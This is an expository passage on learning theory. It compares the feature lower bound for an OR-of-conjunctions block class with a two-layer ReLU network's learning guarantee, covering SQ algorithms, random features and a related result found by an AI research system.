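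The question is whether a successful network's running time must be at least proportional to the dimension complexity, excluding artificial networks. The exclusion is necessary because *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that specially designed networks trained by SGD can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. This includes parities (products of an unknown set of coordinates), whose dimension complexity is exponential in $d$.

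### An OR of conjunctions

*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) answered a version of the question for statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which learn only from limited-precision averages over the data. The input consists of $m$ blocks of $m^2$ bits, so $d=m^3$. From here on, $m$ is the number of blocks, not an intrinsic dimension. For example, $m=10$ gives ten blocks of 100 bits, or 1,000 bits in total. Each block has a conjunction, a rule that requires some of the block's bits to be 1 and others to be 0 and ignores the rest. The label is $+1$ if the input satisfies at least one of the $m$ conjunctions, and $-1$ otherwise.

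The inputs can be uniformly distributed over all $2^d$ bit strings, so they need not be low-dimensional. The target, however, is a multi-index model with $m=d^{1/3}$ directions, because the label depends only on how many requirements of each of the $m$ conjunctions the input violates. Each count is a linear function of the bits, and a conjunction is satisfied when its count is zero. For $d=1{,}000$, ten linear functions determine the label.

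A fixed feature map for this class needs at least $2^{cm}$ features, for some constant $c>0$. The labels form a table with a row for each input and a column for each target. If $p$ features represented every target, the numbers $\langle w_h,\phi(x)\rangle$ would form a second table with the same signs and rank at most $p$. Patel uses a theorem of Razborov and Sherstov that any table with the same signs as a certain part of the label table has rank at least $2^{cm}$.

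Patel's SQ algorithm needs far less time than this, roughly $\exp(m^{2/3})$ up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If the two labels are about equally common, some conjunction holds on at least a $1/(3m)$ fraction of inputs. The label is $+1$ whenever that conjunction holds, so the conjunction alone predicts the label with accuracy at least $\tfrac12+1/(5m)$. The algorithm looks for the best conjunction in each block, then uses boosting to combine many predictors that are slightly better than chance into an accurate one.

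### How a two-layer network learns the class

Barzilai proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class under every input distribution, in time

$$\exp\!\big(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon))\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the expected fraction of mistakes. Each neuron receives only one block, given as its $m^2$ bits followed by their negations. Exactly half of these $2m^2$ entries are 1. The first layer takes a single gradient step that uses only the sign of each component, so each weight changes by one or not at all. SGD then trains the output weights with the first layer fixed.

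The first step turns some neurons into counters. When computing the gradient, the procedure adds random noise to every neuron's bias, separately for each example. By chance, some neurons are active only on a small set $U$ of examples, all labelled $+1$. For such a neuron with a positive output weight, the step adds one to the weight of every entry that is 1 in at least one example in $U$. Because every example has the same number of 1s, the neuron's new input is approximately a constant minus the number of 1s among the entries that are 0 throughout $U$.

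For example, let $m=2$, so that a block has four bits, and suppose the conjunction requires the first bit to be 1 and the second to be 0. If $U$ contains the blocks 1010 and 1001, the only entries that are 0 in both are the second bit and the negation of the first. The neuron therefore counts violations, so its count is 0 for every block that satisfies the conjunction and 2 for 0110. If $U$ contained only 1010, the neuron would also count the fourth bit and the negation of the third, so 1001 would have a count of 2 even though it satisfies the conjunction.

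A few examples are enough to make the count nearly correct. We choose a cutoff $r$ and keep adding to $U$ any training example that satisfies the conjunction but has a count above $r$. Each addition removes more than $r$ entries from the count, so there can be at most $2m^2/r$ additions. Once no such example remains in a large training batch, such inputs must also be rare under whatever distribution produced the batch, which is why the result holds for every distribution.

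An input with a count of at most $r$ may still violate the conjunction. To detect violations, the proof uses a polynomial in their number that equals 1 at zero and is close to 0 from 1 to $r$. Chebyshev polynomials do this with degree only about $\sqrt r$. Combinations of counter neurons with different biases can approximate the product of this polynomial and the cutoff. This product is close to 1 when the input satisfies the conjunction and close to 0 otherwise. Adding these products over all blocks gives the label.

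The cutoff $r$ affects the number of neurons in two ways. A neuron is active on exactly the right set $U$ with probability roughly $\exp(-m^2/r)$, so it takes roughly $\exp(m^2/r)$ neurons to get one that is. The polynomial requires roughly $\exp(\sqrt r)$ neurons. Both estimates ignore constants and logarithms in the exponents. The exponents $m^2/r$ and $\sqrt r$ are equal at $r=m^{4/3}$, where both are $m^{2/3}$. For $m=1{,}000$, the cutoff is 10,000 and both exponents are 100, while the exponent in the lower bound for fixed features is proportional to 1,000.

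This comparison leaves out the logarithms, which matter at any realistic size. With all constants set to one and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon)$ falls below $m$ only once $m$ reaches about 100 million. The constant in Barzilai's choice of width is also at least 960 cubed, or nearly 900 million, so the separation is only asymptotic.

### Features and running time, not examples

The lower bound is on the number of features, and it does not show that a kernel method needs more examples than a network. A learner with unlimited computing time would need few examples, because it could search all the targets for one that fits the data. There are at most $3^d$ targets, since each bit can be required to be 1, required to be 0, or ignored. By a standard counting bound, about $1.1\,d/\varepsilon$ examples are enough for this search. For $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is about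 11,000, far below the number in Barzilai's guarantee for the network.

The lower bound also requires one feature map to represent every target exactly. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) shows that this requirement matters. If SGD with gradients of limited precision learns a class under every distribution, then for any way of drawing targets at random from the class, a polynomial number of random features can approximate most of the targets. The polynomial depends on the number of training steps, the number of weights and the precision.

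Their proof first converts SGD into an SQ algorithm, so the rest of the proof also applies to Patel's algorithm. This implies that roughly $\exp(m^{2/3})$ random features, up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent, can approximate most targets in the block class. The $2^{cm}$ bound therefore does not extend to features that only have to approximate most targets.

### The block architecture and the training procedure

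The network's architecture separates the blocks, so the network does not have to learn them. The comparison is still fair because the lower bound covers every feature map, including those designed with knowledge of the blocks. However, the theorem does not cover fully connected networks, which would have to learn the blocks from the data.

The training procedure is also unusual, and the proof depends on its details. The noise selects the sets $U$, and using only the signs of the gradient increases all the relevant weights by the same amount. Barzilai describes the question of Feldman and colleagues as settled, but leaves open whether ordinary SGD without added noise can achieve a similar separation.

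Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, ask a stricter version of the question, which is whether the dimension complexity is at most a constant times the number of weights times the number of steps when plain SGD trains a fully connected ReLU network. Their AI system for theory research proved that this bound holds for two-layer networks without biases when reversing the sign of every input coordinate always reverses the label and the expected error is below $1/(2(d+1))$. Since $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$, the part of such a network that changes sign with the input is linear. Every target in the class is then the sign of a linear function of the input, so the $d$ original coordinates suffice as features.
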